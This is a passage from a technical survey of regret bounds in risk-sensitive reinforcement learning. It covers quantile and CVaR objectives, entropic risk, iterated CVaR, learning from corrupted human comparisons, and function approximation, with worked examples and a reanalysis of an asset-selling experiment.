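Neither algorithm uses Bernstein bonuses, even though they gave the best results for the mean and for CVaR. For both of those objectives, the bonus only has to cover the error in an average over next states.

A tiny error in one probability can change an action's quantile value by almost H, because the quantile is not an average. No bonus that shrinks smoothly with the number of visits covers such a change. Optimising over a set of models avoids the problem, since optimism requires only that the set contain the true model.

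The price is a cruder accounting of errors. The l1 distance treats all next states alike, whether or not they lead to different returns, and the confidence set has to cover all S probabilities together, as in UCRL2. In the quantile bound, the runs that separate with m steps left also count as differing by the full m, so nothing plays the role of the variances that add up to a single variance over the episode. After division by H to normalise the return, the bound still grows in proportion to H, while the leading term of the best CVaR bound doesn't depend on H at all. (Some of this difference, a factor of √H, is due to transition probabilities that vary from step to step.)

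In their 2025 preprint, Alipour-Vaezi and colleagues suggest that Bernstein-type bonuses might save a factor of √H, but they leave the analysis to future work. One possible route is to use the search over targets from the planning section. A learner could then attach a Bernstein bonus to the probability of exceeding a target instead of to the quantile, though neither paper includes this approach.

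Planning is another obstacle, because the theorem for UCB-BQRL assumes that the learner can solve its optimisation problem exactly in every episode. The paper's planner, EVI-BQ, works backwards and stores, for each state, every distribution of the remaining return that some policy can achieve. It has to do this for each of the infinitely many models in the confidence set. Even for a single model with two states and two actions, the number of distributions per state can reach 2 billion for five steps and 10^308 for ten. Alipour-Vaezi and colleagues describe EVI-BQ as a theoretical tool. They don't expect a fast exact method, because they prove that evaluating even one policy's quantile is PP-hard.

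### Selling an asset

The paper's experiment uses a simplified planner on a problem small enough to check by hand. A seller has ten periods to accept an offer. The first offer is always 5, and each later one is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 24. The return is the accepted offer divided by 24, or 0 if the seller never accepts. The model-based learners know these rules but not the offer probabilities.

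The simplified planner departs from the theory in three ways:

- It considers six models instead of the whole confidence set: the estimate itself, one version shifted towards a favourable offer, and four random variations.
- It keeps only one return distribution for each offer and period, the one with the best buffered quantile from that point on.
- It uses a tuned confidence radius instead of the one in the theorem.

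Alipour-Vaezi and colleagues compared UCB-BQRL with UCBVI and five other methods, including Q-learning and the policy-gradient method PPO. They tuned UCB-BQRL separately for each tau and the others once, at tau = 0.5. Each method then ran for 2,000 episodes with each of three new random seeds. The score adds up, over all episodes, how far the quantile of the current policy falls short of a reference value:

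| | Cumulative gap, tau = 0.5 | Cumulative gap, tau = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| UCB-BQRL | 1.15 | 0.79 |
| UCBVI | 9.13 | 2.79 |
| Best of the other five | 114.43 | 56.38 |

The paper uses three seeds, so it treats the spread between runs as descriptive only. The learned rules look sensible. In the first period, UCB-BQRL would accept an offer of 14 or more at tau = 0.1, 22 or more at tau = 0.5, and only 24 at tau = 0.9. In later periods it accepts lower offers because fewer chances remain.

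The reference value is also approximate, because it comes from a planner that keeps at most 16 distributions at a time. But this problem has a simple exact solution. To have the best chance of getting at least w, the seller should accept any offer of w or more. Nine new offers arrive, so the seller fails to get w or more with probability (w/25)^9. This probability is 0.47 for w = 23 and 0.69 for w = 24, so the best achievable median is 23/24.

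With the true offer probabilities, the simplified planner's recursion produces exactly the three first-period thresholds above, so we can also work out how good its rules are. The last column shows the policy with the best mean, which is what UCBVI tries to learn:

| tau | Best achievable quantile | UCB-BQRL's rule | Policy with the best mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19/24 | 13/24 | 17/24 |
| 0.5 | 23/24 | 22/24 | 22/24 |
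| 0.9 | 24/24 | 24/24 | 24/24 |

At tau = 0.9, the policy with the best mean also has the best quantile. The scores of 0.79 and 2.79 therefore reflect only how quickly each algorithm learned, and the difference amounts to about two bad episodes out of 2,000.

At tau = 0.5, both algorithms approach a median of 22/24, one step below the best. A shortfall of 1/24 per episode would add up to 83 over the run, so a score of 1.15 almost certainly means the reference value was too low. The two algorithms' scores would have been much closer in relative terms if measured against the true optimum.

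At tau = 0.1, UCB-BQRL learns a rule with a *lower* 0.1-quantile than the policy with the best mean. This result is the most damaging because tau = 0.1 is the only risk-averse case. The paper doesn't report quantile gaps for this case. It reports cumulative regret in the mean, which was 229 for UCB-BQRL and 16 for UCBVI, and takes UCB-BQRL's second place as a sign that caution did little harm to its mean performance. The reconstructed rule would have a cumulative regret of about 227, close to the reported 229.

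This happens because the planner keeps only one return distribution for each offer and period. In effect, it optimizes the 0.1-quantile of the remaining return anew in every period. Near the end it accepts very low offers, which lowers the estimated value of waiting, so it accepts lower offers in earlier periods too. The best rule for tau = 0.1 holds out for 19 until the last period, even though this fails 8% of the time. The exact planner would find this rule because it compares whole policies from the start.

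The experiment also shows that ρ can be very small in an ordinary problem. Under the policy with the best mean, the return falls below 22/24 with probability about 0.498, so at tau = 0.5 the plateau width ρ is less than 0.002. The term exp(tau/ρ) in the regret bound is then above 10^100, although both algorithms learned good rules for the median within 2,000 episodes.

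## Do other ways of being risk-averse have the same cost?

For CVaR of the whole return, the best possible worst-case regret grows like 1/√tau. Entropic risk and iterated CVaR, two other risk-averse objectives, are easier to plan for because the agent doesn't need a budget, but their regret can be far larger because it can grow exponentially with the length of the episode.

### Entropic risk

Entropic risk passes the return through an exponential before averaging it:

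entropic value of X = (1/β) · log E[exp(βX)]

The agent is risk-averse if β is negative and risk-seeking if β is positive. (*Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (Mortensen and Talebi, 2025) uses the opposite sign.) For β near zero, the entropic value is roughly the mean plus β/2 times the variance. As β falls towards minus infinity, the entropic value approaches the worst possible return. Policy B from the first section, which returns 0 with probability 0.06 and 1 otherwise, has an entropic value of 0.54 at β = −5 and 0.28 at β = −10. Policy A always returns 0.5, so the agent prefers B at β = −5 and A at β = −10.

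Planning is simple because exp(β(r₁ + r₂)) equals exp(βr₁) times exp(βr₂). The rewards already collected multiply the exponential for every available action by the same number, so they don't affect which action is best. The agent needs only its state and the step number:

V_h(s) = max over actions a of { r + (1/β) · log E[exp(β · V_{h+1}(s′))] }

An agent that re-solves the problem halfway through an episode also finds no reason to change its plan.

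Yingjie Fei and colleagues proved the first regret bound for this objective in 2020. It contained a factor of exp(|β|H²), which they removed a year later. Liang and Luo (2024), in *Bridging Distributional and Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Provable Regret Bounds*, reached the improved rate with a different algorithm. It estimates the distribution of returns and, like CVaR-UCB, moves some probability from the lowest outcomes to the highest possible one. With rewards of up to 1 per step and transition probabilities that can change from step to step, the bound is

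regret ≤ order of ((exp(|β|H) − 1)/|β|) · H√(S²AK).

In a test with five steps and β = −1.1, their algorithm had lower regret over 10,000 episodes than Fei and colleagues' 2021 algorithm.

Essakine and Vernade (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification*, halved the exponent. Their leading term is

((exp(|β|G/2) − exp(−|β|G/2))/|β|) · √(SAHK),

where G is the largest total reward that an episode can produce. G is at most H and can be much smaller, for example when the agent gets a reward only for success at the end.

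### Why the cost is exponential

Suppose H = 10, β = −1, and a policy returns 10 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. If it never fails, its entropic value is 10. A failure probability of exp(−10), or about 1 in 22,000, lowers that value to 9.31. The same failure probability lowers the mean by only 0.0005 and the CVaR at tau = 0.05 by 0.009. A learner that maximises the entropic value therefore has to measure failure rates that barely affect the other two objectives.

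The probability exp(−|β|H) plays the same role here as tau does for CVaR. The regret grows as the inverse square root of this probability, or exp(|β|H/2). The older bounds grow as its inverse, as the Hoeffding bound for CVaR has 1/tau instead of 1/√tau.

A Bernstein bonus recovers the square root in this case too, but the proof also needs a tighter bound on the difference between two logarithms. Hu and Leung (2023) explain in *A Tighter Problem-Dependent Regret Bound for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* that earlier proofs replaced this difference with the difference between the exponentials inside the logarithms. Dividing the difference between the exponentials by the policy's own exponential gives a much smaller bound. Hu and Leung used this to get the smaller exponent for some MDPs, and Essakine and Vernade got it for all MDPs.

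The exponential growth in H comes partly from the choice of units. If β stays fixed while longer episodes allow larger returns, the agent becomes more sensitive to the same relative loss. Liang and Luo recommend choosing β of order 1/H, which makes the bound polynomial in H. The table shows the factor that depends on β after scaling the return to between 0 and 1, taking G = H:

| Size of β times H | Earlier bounds | 2026 bound |
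|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 1.04 |
| 5 | 29 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 2,203 | 15 |
| 20 | 24 million | 1,101 |

The 2026 bound has a lower-order term that still contains exp(|β|H), even when G is small. With 20 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and β = −1, the leading term exceeds this term only after about 7 billion episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms.

### A lower bound with a faulty step

In 2020, Fei and colleagues also gave a lower bound on the regret of any algorithm, of order

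((exp(|β|H/2) − 1)/|β|) · √(T log T), where T = KH.

Liang and Luo found a mistake in the last step of the proof. The proof establishes the bound with K in place of T, then replaces K with KH, which raises the claimed minimum by a factor of at least √H. The inequality cited for this step shows only that the exponential factor is at least of order H, so it doesn't justify adding a factor of √H while keeping the exponential factor unchanged.

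The corrected bound has √(K log K) instead of √(T log T). Liang and Luo write that the corrected bound no longer reflects the exponential influence of risk and horizon, but their formula keeps the whole exponential factor. The mistake therefore doesn't undermine the main conclusion that exponential regret is unavoidable when |β|H is large.

The 2020 proof used a two-armed bandit, so its bound does not depend on S or A. Liang and Luo proved a bound that depends on both, of order ((exp(βH/6) − 1)/β) · √(SAT), but only for a risk-seeking agent, and left the risk-averse case open. Essakine and Vernade's construction covers both cases. For a risk-averse agent, it makes failures about as rare as exp(−|β|H), and the resulting lower bound matches the leading term of their upper bound up to logarithmic factors.

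### Iterated CVaR

The CVaR objective discussed so far is static, meaning that it measures risk once, on the whole return. Du, Wang and Huang (2022), in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, study iterated CVaR, which measures risk again at every step:

V_h(s) = max over actions a of { r + CVaR of V_{h+1}(s′) at level tau }

This is the ordinary recursion for the mean, with CVaR in place of the average over next states. The best policy depends only on the state and the step.

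The two objectives can disagree after only two random steps. Suppose tau = 0.1 and the agent can choose a safe option that always returns 0.5. The alternative relies on a main system and a backup, which fail independently with probability 0.1 each. It returns 0 if both fail and 1 otherwise.

| | Static CVaR | Iterated CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Safe option | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Main system with backup | 0.9 | 0 |

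The probability that both systems fail is 0.01, so the static CVaR is 1 − 0.01/0.1 = 0.9. The iterated CVaR is computed backwards. Once the main system has failed, the worst tenth of outcomes are those where the backup fails too, so the value is 0. At the start, the worst tenth of outcomes are those where the main system fails, so the value is again 0 and the backup adds nothing to the iterated CVaR.

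*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (Deng, Khan and Zou, 2025) gives an equivalent description of iterated CVaR in which an adversary changes the transition probabilities. At every step, the adversary may multiply the probability of any next state by up to 1/tau, as long as the probabilities still sum to 1. In the example, it can make both failures certain. For static CVaR, the adversary can multiply the probability of a whole episode by at most 1/tau, so the chance of a double failure rises only from 0.01 to 0.1.

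Iterated CVaR usually leads to more cautious behaviour than static CVaR, but not always. Suppose tau = 0.5 and a fair coin decides between two branches. One branch always returns 0.5, and the other returns 0 with probability 0.1 and 1 otherwise. The static CVaR is 0.45, because the worst half of outcomes includes the zeros. Under iterated CVaR, the second branch is worth 0.8, so the worst half of the first step is the branch worth 0.5. The iterated CVaR is therefore 0.5, and the zeros do not affect it. An agent offered a certain 0.47 instead would accept it under static CVaR and gamble under iterated CVaR.

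Du and colleagues recommend the static version when bad situations are harmful but not fatal, as in finance. They prefer the iterated version when the agent must avoid catastrophic states at every stage, as when flying an unmanned helicopter near people.

### Learning about rare states

The algorithm of Du and colleagues computes the CVaR of the estimated next values and adds a bonus of (H/tau)·√(L/N), where L is a logarithm and N the number of visits. With rewards of up to 1 per step, its regret is at most of order

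min{ 1/√w, 1/√(tau^(H−1)) } · (HS/tau) · √(AHK),

up to logarithms. Here w is the smallest positive probability with which any policy visits any state at any step. With tau = 0.05 and H = 10, the second expression in the braces is about 716,000. If every reachable state has a visit probability of at least 0.001, the first is at most 32.

The backup example shows why the factor is exponential. Iterated CVaR gives full weight to what happens after the main system fails, but the learner sees that state in only a tenth of its episodes. If the value depends on a state that follows H − 1 such failures in a row, that state may occur with probability tau^(H−1). Deng and colleagues list a lower bound from the earlier paper with the same exponential dependence, so a better algorithm can't remove this factor.

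A simulator can. Deng and colleagues assume a generative model, which returns a random next state for any state and action on request, so the learner never has to reach a rare state by acting. Their problem has no fixed end. Instead, a discount factor γ below 1 reduces the weight of a reward t steps ahead to γ^t, and 1/(1 − γ) takes the place of H. To find a policy within ε of the best, the number of samples is, up to logarithms,

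- at most of order SA/(tau²·(1 − γ)⁴·ε²);
- in the worst case, at least of order (1 − γ·tau)·SA/(tau·(1 − γ)⁴·ε²).

Neither bound is exponential in the horizon, because errors add up over the steps instead of multiplying. If the estimate of each next-state value is off by at most some amount, the CVaR of those values is off by at most the same amount.

Deng and colleagues describe the bounds as matching for any constant tau, but this treats a factor of 1/(tau·(1 − γ·tau)) as a constant. With tau = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, that factor is about 21. The bounds match without this assumption when tau is at least γ, where both become SA/((1 − γ)³·ε²), the same as for the mean. With γ = 0.9, that means averaging at least the worst 90% of outcomes, which is only slightly risk-averse. The improvement for tau at least γ comes from a Bernstein analysis. For smaller tau, this analysis gives no better rate than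 Hoeffding, because the adversary's transition probabilities can differ too much from the real ones for the variance argument to help.

Entropic risk requires exponentially many samples even with a simulator. Mortensen and Talebi study entropic risk applied again at each step of a discounted problem, and prove that the number of samples must grow at least like exp(|β|/(1 − γ)). The number their algorithm needs grows roughly like the square of that factor. Unlike with iterated CVaR, a single transition can already be hard to estimate well enough, as with the failure rate of 1 in 22,000.

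### The worst path

As tau approaches 0, the bounds for iterated CVaR go to infinity, but the problem itself becomes easier. The objective, like that of static CVaR, becomes the lowest total reward that a policy can receive. Du and colleagues call this problem worst-path reinforcement learning. The recursion then uses a minimum over possible next states instead of CVaR.

Let p_min be the smallest positive transition probability. When tau is at most p_min, the learner needs to know only which next states are possible, not how likely they are. Deng and colleagues show that about SA/p_min samples from a simulator are then enough to find an exactly optimal policy, and that no algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. Their other lower bound doesn't apply here, because the hard problems used to prove it contain transitions with probabilities below tau.

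For example, with 20 states, 4 actions and p_min = 0.01, a learner that samples each state-action pair 738 times (about 59,000 samples in total) has at most a 5% chance of missing the worst next state of any pair.

Without a simulator, the algorithm of Du and colleagues has a regret bound that doesn't grow with K. But unless the learner is given a lower limit on p_min, it can't rule out a disastrous next state that it has never encountered, so it may be unable to determine when it has finished.

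### Optimised certainty equivalents

CVaR and risk-averse entropic risk belong to the same family, the optimised certainty equivalents (OCEs). Each one has a utility function u, which is concave and so penalises losses more than it rewards equal gains:

OCE(X) = max over b of { b + E[u(X − b)] }

One interpretation is that the agent takes a certain amount b now and accepts the uncertain remainder X − b later. The choice of u gives the familiar objectives:

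- u(t) = min(t/tau, 0) gives CVaR. Substituting it produces the threshold formula.
- u(t) = (exp(βt) − 1)/β, with β negative, gives entropic risk. The best b is then the entropic value itself.
- u(t) = t − ct², held constant after its peak, gives the mean minus c times the variance, provided that no return is more than 1/(2c) above the mean.

In a 2025 paper on reductions, Wang and colleagues show that the budget method works for the whole family. The agent tracks its budget as before and receives only one reward, u(X − b), at the end of the episode.

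As with CVaR, the learner can run any optimistic algorithm for the mean on the augmented MDP, starting each episode with the budget b that maximises b plus the algorithm's optimistic value. If that algorithm is UCBVI and returns lie between 0 and 1, the regret is at most of order M·√(SAHK), where M is the largest absolute value of u(t) for t between −1 and 1.

M is 1/tau for CVaR, (exp(|β|) − 1)/|β| for entropic risk and 1 + c for the mean–variance objective. A general argument is therefore enough to separate objectives that increase the regret bound a little from those that increase it a lot. The bound it gives is not tight, because the best bounds for CVaR and entropic risk replace the main part of M with its square root.

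Xu, Gao and He (2023), in *Regret Bounds for Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, instead apply the OCE again at every step. This removes the need for a budget, as in iterated CVaR, which is a special case of their method. Their bonus is proportional to |u(−x)|, where x is the largest reward still available, so a more risk-averse utility leads to more exploration. Their regret bound has the best possible dependence on K and A, up to logarithmic factors.

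For entropic risk without discounting, the static and recursive versions are identical, because the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials. In general, though, they are different objectives, and a bound for one does not imply a bound for the other. Wang and colleagues consider the static version easier to interpret because it describes the return someone actually receives.

### Comparing the costs

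The table shows how the risk-dependent factor in the best regret bounds above changes when the episode doubles in length. The values are for tau = 0.05 and β = −1, with the return scaled to between 0 and 1 after applying the objective. The iterated CVaR result is for the case where some states are too rare for w to help.

| Objective | Factor | H = 10 | H = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static CVaR | 1/√tau | 4.5 | 4.5 |
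| Entropic risk | about exp(H/2)/H | 15 | 1,101 |
| Iterated CVaR | 1/tau^((H+1)/2) | 14 million | 46 trillion |

The statistical penalty for static CVaR is only a power of 1/tau, whatever the horizon. The other two objectives avoid the budget, but they can depend on events whose probability shrinks exponentially as the episode gets longer. Essakine and Vernade regard the exponential factor as an intrinsic statistical penalty of entropic risk, caused by its focus on rare events. They count its simpler planning as a separate advantage. They add that CVaR's good rates need assumptions about the return distribution, but Chen's August 2026 result removed that requirement.

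These factors don't show which algorithm performs better, because each regret measures a different loss. In the backup example, a learner that plays the safe option for 1,000 episodes has a static CVaR regret of 400, an iterated CVaR regret of 0, and an entropic regret of 319 at β = −5.

There is also no fixed conversion between tau and β. One way to match them is to find the values at which an agent is indifferent between a guaranteed return of 0.5 and a gamble that returns 0 with some small probability and 1 otherwise. If that probability is 0.06, the matching values are tau = 0.12 and β = −5.5, and the risk factors are almost equal, at 2.9 for CVaR and 2.8 for entropic risk. If the probability is 0.001, the matching values are tau = 0.002 and β = −13.8, and the risk factors are 22 for CVaR and 72 for entropic risk.

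## Do the guarantees survive unknown rewards and large state spaces?

The regret bound of order √(SAK/tau) for static CVaR assumes known reward distributions and an MDP small enough to count visits to each state. Other papers drop one of these assumptions and still prove bounds that grow like √K, but the dependence on tau often gets worse. When rewards are inferred from human comparisons, random noise contributes a factor of 1/√tau to the bound, and deliberately false answers contribute a factor of 1/tau. Most bounds for large state spaces have 1/tau in the leading term.

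### Comparisons instead of rewards

Bastani and colleagues' learner doesn't know the rewards in advance, but it observes a numerical reward after every step. For many tasks nobody can supply such numbers, but people can say which of two attempts they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) infers the rewards from these comparisons. *Provably Efficient Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Human Feedback* (2023) does this for iterated CVaR, and *RA-PbRL* (2024) proves regret bounds for nested and static versions of what it calls quantile risk. Both assume that any errors in people's answers are random. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, study static CVaR when an adversary can flip up to C answers over K episodes.

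The protocol fixes one reference episode before learning starts. After each new episode, a person says whether it was better than the reference. The probability of a "yes" is a known increasing function of the difference in return, such as the logistic curve. The adversary sees the honest answer and may flip it. The learner gets only one answer per episode, so it can't detect a flip by asking again. It must also be given an upper bound on C.

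Measuring every return against the same reference subtracts a constant from each one. This lowers every policy's CVaR by that constant, so the regret does not change.

Ni and Lai assume that the return is a weighted sum of d known features, with unknown weights. The method suits problems where a few features describe the reward, because a separate reward for every step, state and action would need HSA features, or 800 with H = 10 steps, S = 20 states and A = 4 actions. The bound also depends on kappa, a lower limit on the slope of the function that links the difference in return between two episodes to the probability that one is preferred. On the logistic curve, the slope is 0.25 when the episodes are equally good and only 0.045 when their returns differ by 3, so if one episode nearly always wins, it is hard to tell from the answers how much better it is.

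### Limiting the damage from a flip

The learner fits the reward weights to the answers so far and builds a confidence set around the estimate. A false answer does the most damage when it concerns features that few other answers cover. Before each answer arrives, the learner therefore computes an uncertainty score u for the episode. If every episode involved a single feature, u would be about 1/√(kappa·N), where N is the number of earlier answers about that feature. The learner then gives the answer a weight of

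min(1, χ/u),

where χ is a fixed threshold. With χ = 0.1 and u = 0.5, for example, the answer counts for a fifth of its normal weight.

One flip can then shift the estimate by at most χ, measured on the scale of the confidence set, so the learner widens the set by χC to allow for all the flips. A smaller χ gives more protection against flips but discards more information from honest answers. Ni and Lai set χ in proportion to √(d/kappa)/C, which makes the allowance for flips about as large as the allowance for noise.

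To plan, the learner searches for the policy, starting budget and reward weights that together give the highest CVaR, with the weights restricted to the confidence set. The search uses the augmented MDP, but the learner never observes a reward, so it subtracts from its budget the reward that its optimistic weights predict. The theorem assumes that the learner can do this search exactly.

If the learner knows the transition probabilities, then with high probability, up to logarithms and lower-order terms,

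CVaR regret ≤ order of (d/kappa)·√(K/alpha) + dC/(kappa·alpha).

Ni and Lai write the risk level tau as alpha, and the whole return here has a fixed scale that doesn't grow with H.

### Why flips cost more than noise

Suppose a risky action leads to a bad outcome with probability alpha. Its CVaR is then the value of that outcome. If the action is played N times, only about alpha·N of the answers concern that outcome.

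- Random noise partly cancels out. It leaves an error of about 1/√(alpha·N), which adds up to order √(K/alpha) over K episodes.
- Flips in the same direction don't cancel. If the adversary spends all C of them on the bad outcome, the error is about C/(alpha·N), which adds up to C/alpha times a logarithm.

With alpha = 0.05 and 1,000 plays, about 50 answers concern the bad outcome. Noise typically moves the share of "yes" answers among them by 0.07, while flipping 20 of them can move it by 0.4.

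No algorithm can avoid the factor of 1/alpha on the number of flipped answers. The learner gets only about C answers about the bad outcome in the first C/alpha episodes, so the adversary can flip enough of them to make a disastrous outcome look harmless.

In the general proof, CVaR is a weighted average over episodes, with weights that average 1 and never exceed 1/alpha. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, these two facts give a noise term of order √(K/alpha). The proof bounds only the total error from answers the learner has down-weighted, and all of that error could fall on episodes with weight 1/alpha, which would multiply it by 1/alpha.

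Ignoring logarithms, the two terms in the bound are equal when C = √(alpha·K). With 100,000 episodes, they are equal at 316 flips for alpha = 1 and at 71 for alpha = 0.05. The bound is not useful if the adversary flips a fixed share of the answers. With kappa = 0.2, alpha = 0.05 and 1% of answers flipped, the second term is dK.

### When the transitions are unknown too

Ni and Lai also treat the case where the learner must estimate the transition probabilities. It builds a confidence set from its visit counts, using the l1 distance as UCB-QRL does, and chooses the most favourable transitions along with the reward weights. This adds a term of order

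(H/alpha)·(SA + S√(AK)).

The leading dependence on the risk level is now 1/alpha, even if every answer is honest. Ni and Lai attribute this to the same sensitivity as in the bandit, where an error of ε in a failure probability changes the CVaR by ε/alpha.

This sensitivity doesn't mean that regret has to grow like 1/tau, because estimates of rare failure probabilities also vary less. The l1 confidence sets don't account for this lower variance, but Bernstein bonuses do, which is how Chen gets regret that grows like 1/√tau with unknown transitions and known rewards.

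### The attack experiments

Ni and Lai tested the algorithm on a two-step problem with nine initial choices, four final outcomes and two reward features. They set alpha to 0.2 and ran 6,000 episodes with 20 flips, using four kinds of attack and ten trials of each. The comparison algorithm gives every answer full weight and widens its confidence set to allow for the largest influence that 20 flips could have. The table gives the range of average final regret across the four attacks:

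| Transitions | Weighted answers | Full weight for every answer |
|---|---|---|
| Known | 2,603–2,700 | 5,367–5,505 |
| Unknown | 3,559–3,630 | 5,943–6,026 |

Weighting roughly halved the regret when the transitions were known, and it won in all ten trials under every attack.

A third learner, which assumed that nobody had tampered with the answers, sometimes had lower regret than either, because its confidence set is smaller and it explores less. Over 6,000 episodes, then, the extra exploration needed for the robust guarantee can add more regret than the attack does. However, with known transitions, the third learner's set retained the true reward weights in only eight of ten trials with 60 flips and in none with 80, while the robust methods' sets retained them in every trial.

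### Bonuses without visit counts

A robot that navigates by camera may never see the same image twice. If each image is a separate state, every count stays at 0 or 1, so a count-based bonus never shrinks. The learner needs a way to treat different states as similar.

Zhao, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Efficient CVaR RL in Low-rank MDPs*, assume that the probability of moving from state s to s′ under action a is the inner product of two vectors of length d, one depending on (s, a) and the other on s′. The number of states can be infinite. The learner knows neither vector, but it has a list of candidate functions that contains the true ones.

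In each round their algorithm, ELA, picks the candidates that make the observed transitions most likely. Let φ be the learned vector for a state and action, and let Σ be the sum of φφᵀ over past data plus a small multiple of the identity matrix. The bonus is proportional to

√(φᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ).

If every state-action pair had its own coordinate, Σ would be a table of visit counts and the bonus would be about 1/√N, as in the tabular case. When pairs share coordinates, visits to one pair also reduce the bonus for others. Suppose d = 2, the data contain 100 visits with φ = (1, 0) and 4 with φ = (0, 1), and the added matrix is the identity. The square root is 0.10 for the first vector and 0.45 for the second. For a pair with φ = (0.6, 0.8) that the agent has never tried, it is 0.36, because the visits provide data on both coordinates. As in CVaR-UCBVI, the learner subtracts the bonus from the estimated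 shortfall.

Zhao and colleagues prove that, when each step's reward is between 0 and 1, the total CVaR gap of the K policies that ELA plans is at most order (1/tau)·H³Ad²·√K, ignoring logarithms. Finding a policy within ε of the best CVaR takes about H⁷A²d⁴/(tau²·ε²) episodes. Neither bound depends on the number of states, but both can be large. With 10 steps, 4 actions, d = 5 and tau = 0.05, the second bound is about 40 trillion episodes to get within 1 of the best CVaR, when returns can reach 10.

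The first result's theorem counts the loss of the policies ELA plans, not the loss in the episodes the agent runs. The two differ because ELA gathers data by following its planned policy up to some step and then acting at random. Wang and colleagues point out in their 2025 paper on reductions that the result is therefore not a regret bound, although it looks like one.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound's dependence on tau is loose, since the tabular lower bound implies only 1/(tau·ε²) episodes. They suggest that a Bernstein bonus could improve the dependence on H. (The paper's conclusion accidentally swaps the names Bernstein and Hoeffding.) They also give a polynomial-time planning method that uses rounded rewards and simulated episodes from the learned model. In the example above, with rewards rounded to multiples of 0.1, the polynomial comes to about 10^47 operations.

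*Provable Risk-Sensitive Distributional Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the bonus with a confidence set. The learner keeps every model that fits the data well enough and plans with the most favourable one. The regret bound grows like √K for any objective that changes by at most a fixed multiple of the largest difference between two cumulative distribution functions. For CVaR, that multiple is H/tau. The quantile doesn't meet this condition, because it can jump when the distribution changes only slightly. For low-rank MDPs, the paper reports a better dependence on d than ELA's.

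### Ignoring what the agent cannot control

In an exogenous block MDP, each observation reveals two hidden parts of the state. The endogenous part, such as a robot's position, takes only a few values and responds to the agent's actions. The exogenous part, such as passing traffic in the robot's camera view, can be arbitrarily complicated, but the agent's actions don't affect how it evolves. Learning a full transition model would require learning to predict the traffic as well.

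Wang and colleagues avoid this by running an existing algorithm, GOLF, on the augmented MDP. GOLF doesn't learn a transition model. It keeps a set of candidate value functions that are consistent with the observed rewards and next states, and acts on the most optimistic one. With the whole return between 0 and 1, the CVaR regret is at most of order

(1/tau)·H·√(nZAK),

up to logarithms and a factor for the size of the candidate class. Z is the number of endogenous states and n is the number of different returns that can occur. A low-rank MDP has the same bound with d in place of Z, and this time it is a true regret bound.

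The factor n appears because GOLF has no model and has to learn values that depend on the budget. CVaR-UCBVI avoids it because the same transition estimates can be used for every budget. The theorem also requires the candidate class to be complete, meaning that a Bellman update of any candidate gives another candidate. GOLF is computationally inefficient because it searches over the whole set of consistent functions.

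The proved dependence on the risk level, written as tau throughout, is:

| Setting | Leading dependence | Type of bound |
|---|---|---|
| Tabular, known rewards | 1/√tau | Regret |
| Comparisons, known transitions | 1/√tau for noise, 1/tau for flips | Regret |
| Comparisons, unknown tabular transitions | 1/tau | Regret |
| Low-rank, ELA | 1/tau | Planned policies only |
| Low-rank, GOLF | 1/tau | Regret |
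| Exogenous block, GOLF | 1/tau | Regret |

Chen's argument for 1/√tau extends beyond the tabular case, but only for fully optimistic algorithms with variance-based bounds. The bounds for GOLF and ELA don't depend on the variance, and ELA's estimates are optimistic only up to an error that shrinks over time.

### An experiment where Markov policies fail

The experiment in the 2025 paper is much smaller than the problems its theorems cover. It has two states, and it tests whether learners that track a budget find policies that others miss. The first reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The agent then chooses between a sure 0.5 and a gamble that pays 1.5 with probability 0.75 and nothing otherwise. At tau = 0.25, the options are:

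| Policy | Returns and probabilities | CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Always gamble | 0 (1/8), 1 (1/8), 1.5 (3/8), 2.5 (3/8) | 0.5 |
| Always play safe | 0.5 (1/2), 1.5 (1/2) | 0.5 |
| Gamble only after a first reward of 0 | 0 (1/8), 1.5 (7/8) | 0.75 |

A Markov policy, which sees only the current state, can't achieve the result in the last row. Choosing at random between the two actions doesn't help, since any policy that gives both actions positive probability has a CVaR below 0.5. A policy that tracks a budget starting at 1.5 can reach a CVaR of 0.75.

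Over ten runs, UCBVI on the augmented MDP reached an average CVaR of 0.75. Natural policy gradient, which improves a policy in small steps and starts from random budgets instead of using bonuses, reached 0.71 ± 0.08 (95% confidence interval). At tau = 0.5, both reached 1.12, compared with 1.0 for the best Markov policy. Tracking the budget made no real difference for entropic risk, because a Markov policy is already optimal there.

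Wang and colleagues also trained neural networks with three policy-gradient methods. All three first settled at the Markov level of 0.5 after about 2,000 steps and reached 0.75 only after about 8,000. Training often diverged when the policy network received the budget as a plain number, so they gave each possible budget its own input.

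## Does low regret make learning safe, and what changes when the agent cannot explore?

Low CVaR regret means the policies a learner plays have, on average, nearly the best achievable CVaR. The learner may still play some terrible policies, and an unlucky run can go badly. An agent that has to learn from existing data can't correct its mistakes by exploring, so it should underestimate the return of policies it knows little about.

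### Nearly the best, on average

If the regret over K episodes is at most R, the average gap to the best CVaR is at most R/K, and at most R/g episodes can have a gap of g or larger. Wang and colleagues write that low CVaR regret "guarantees safe exploration". They are comparing it with the easier goal of finding a policy with high CVaR by the end of training. An algorithm with only that goal can play disastrous policies while it searches without lowering its score, whereas each of those policies adds to regret. The comparison is fair, but an algorithm with low regret can still do a lot of harm.

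Suppose tau = 0.05, one arm always returns 0.5 and another always returns 0. With the logarithm in its bonus set to 10, Bernstein-UCB pulls the second arm about 2,200 times in a million episodes. Its regret is about 1,100, or only 0.001 per episode, but if each episode is one patient's treatment, about 2,200 patients get the worst possible result. CVaR-UCB has a weaker regret bound, but it stops pulling the second arm after about six pulls because its correction adapts to the observed rewards.

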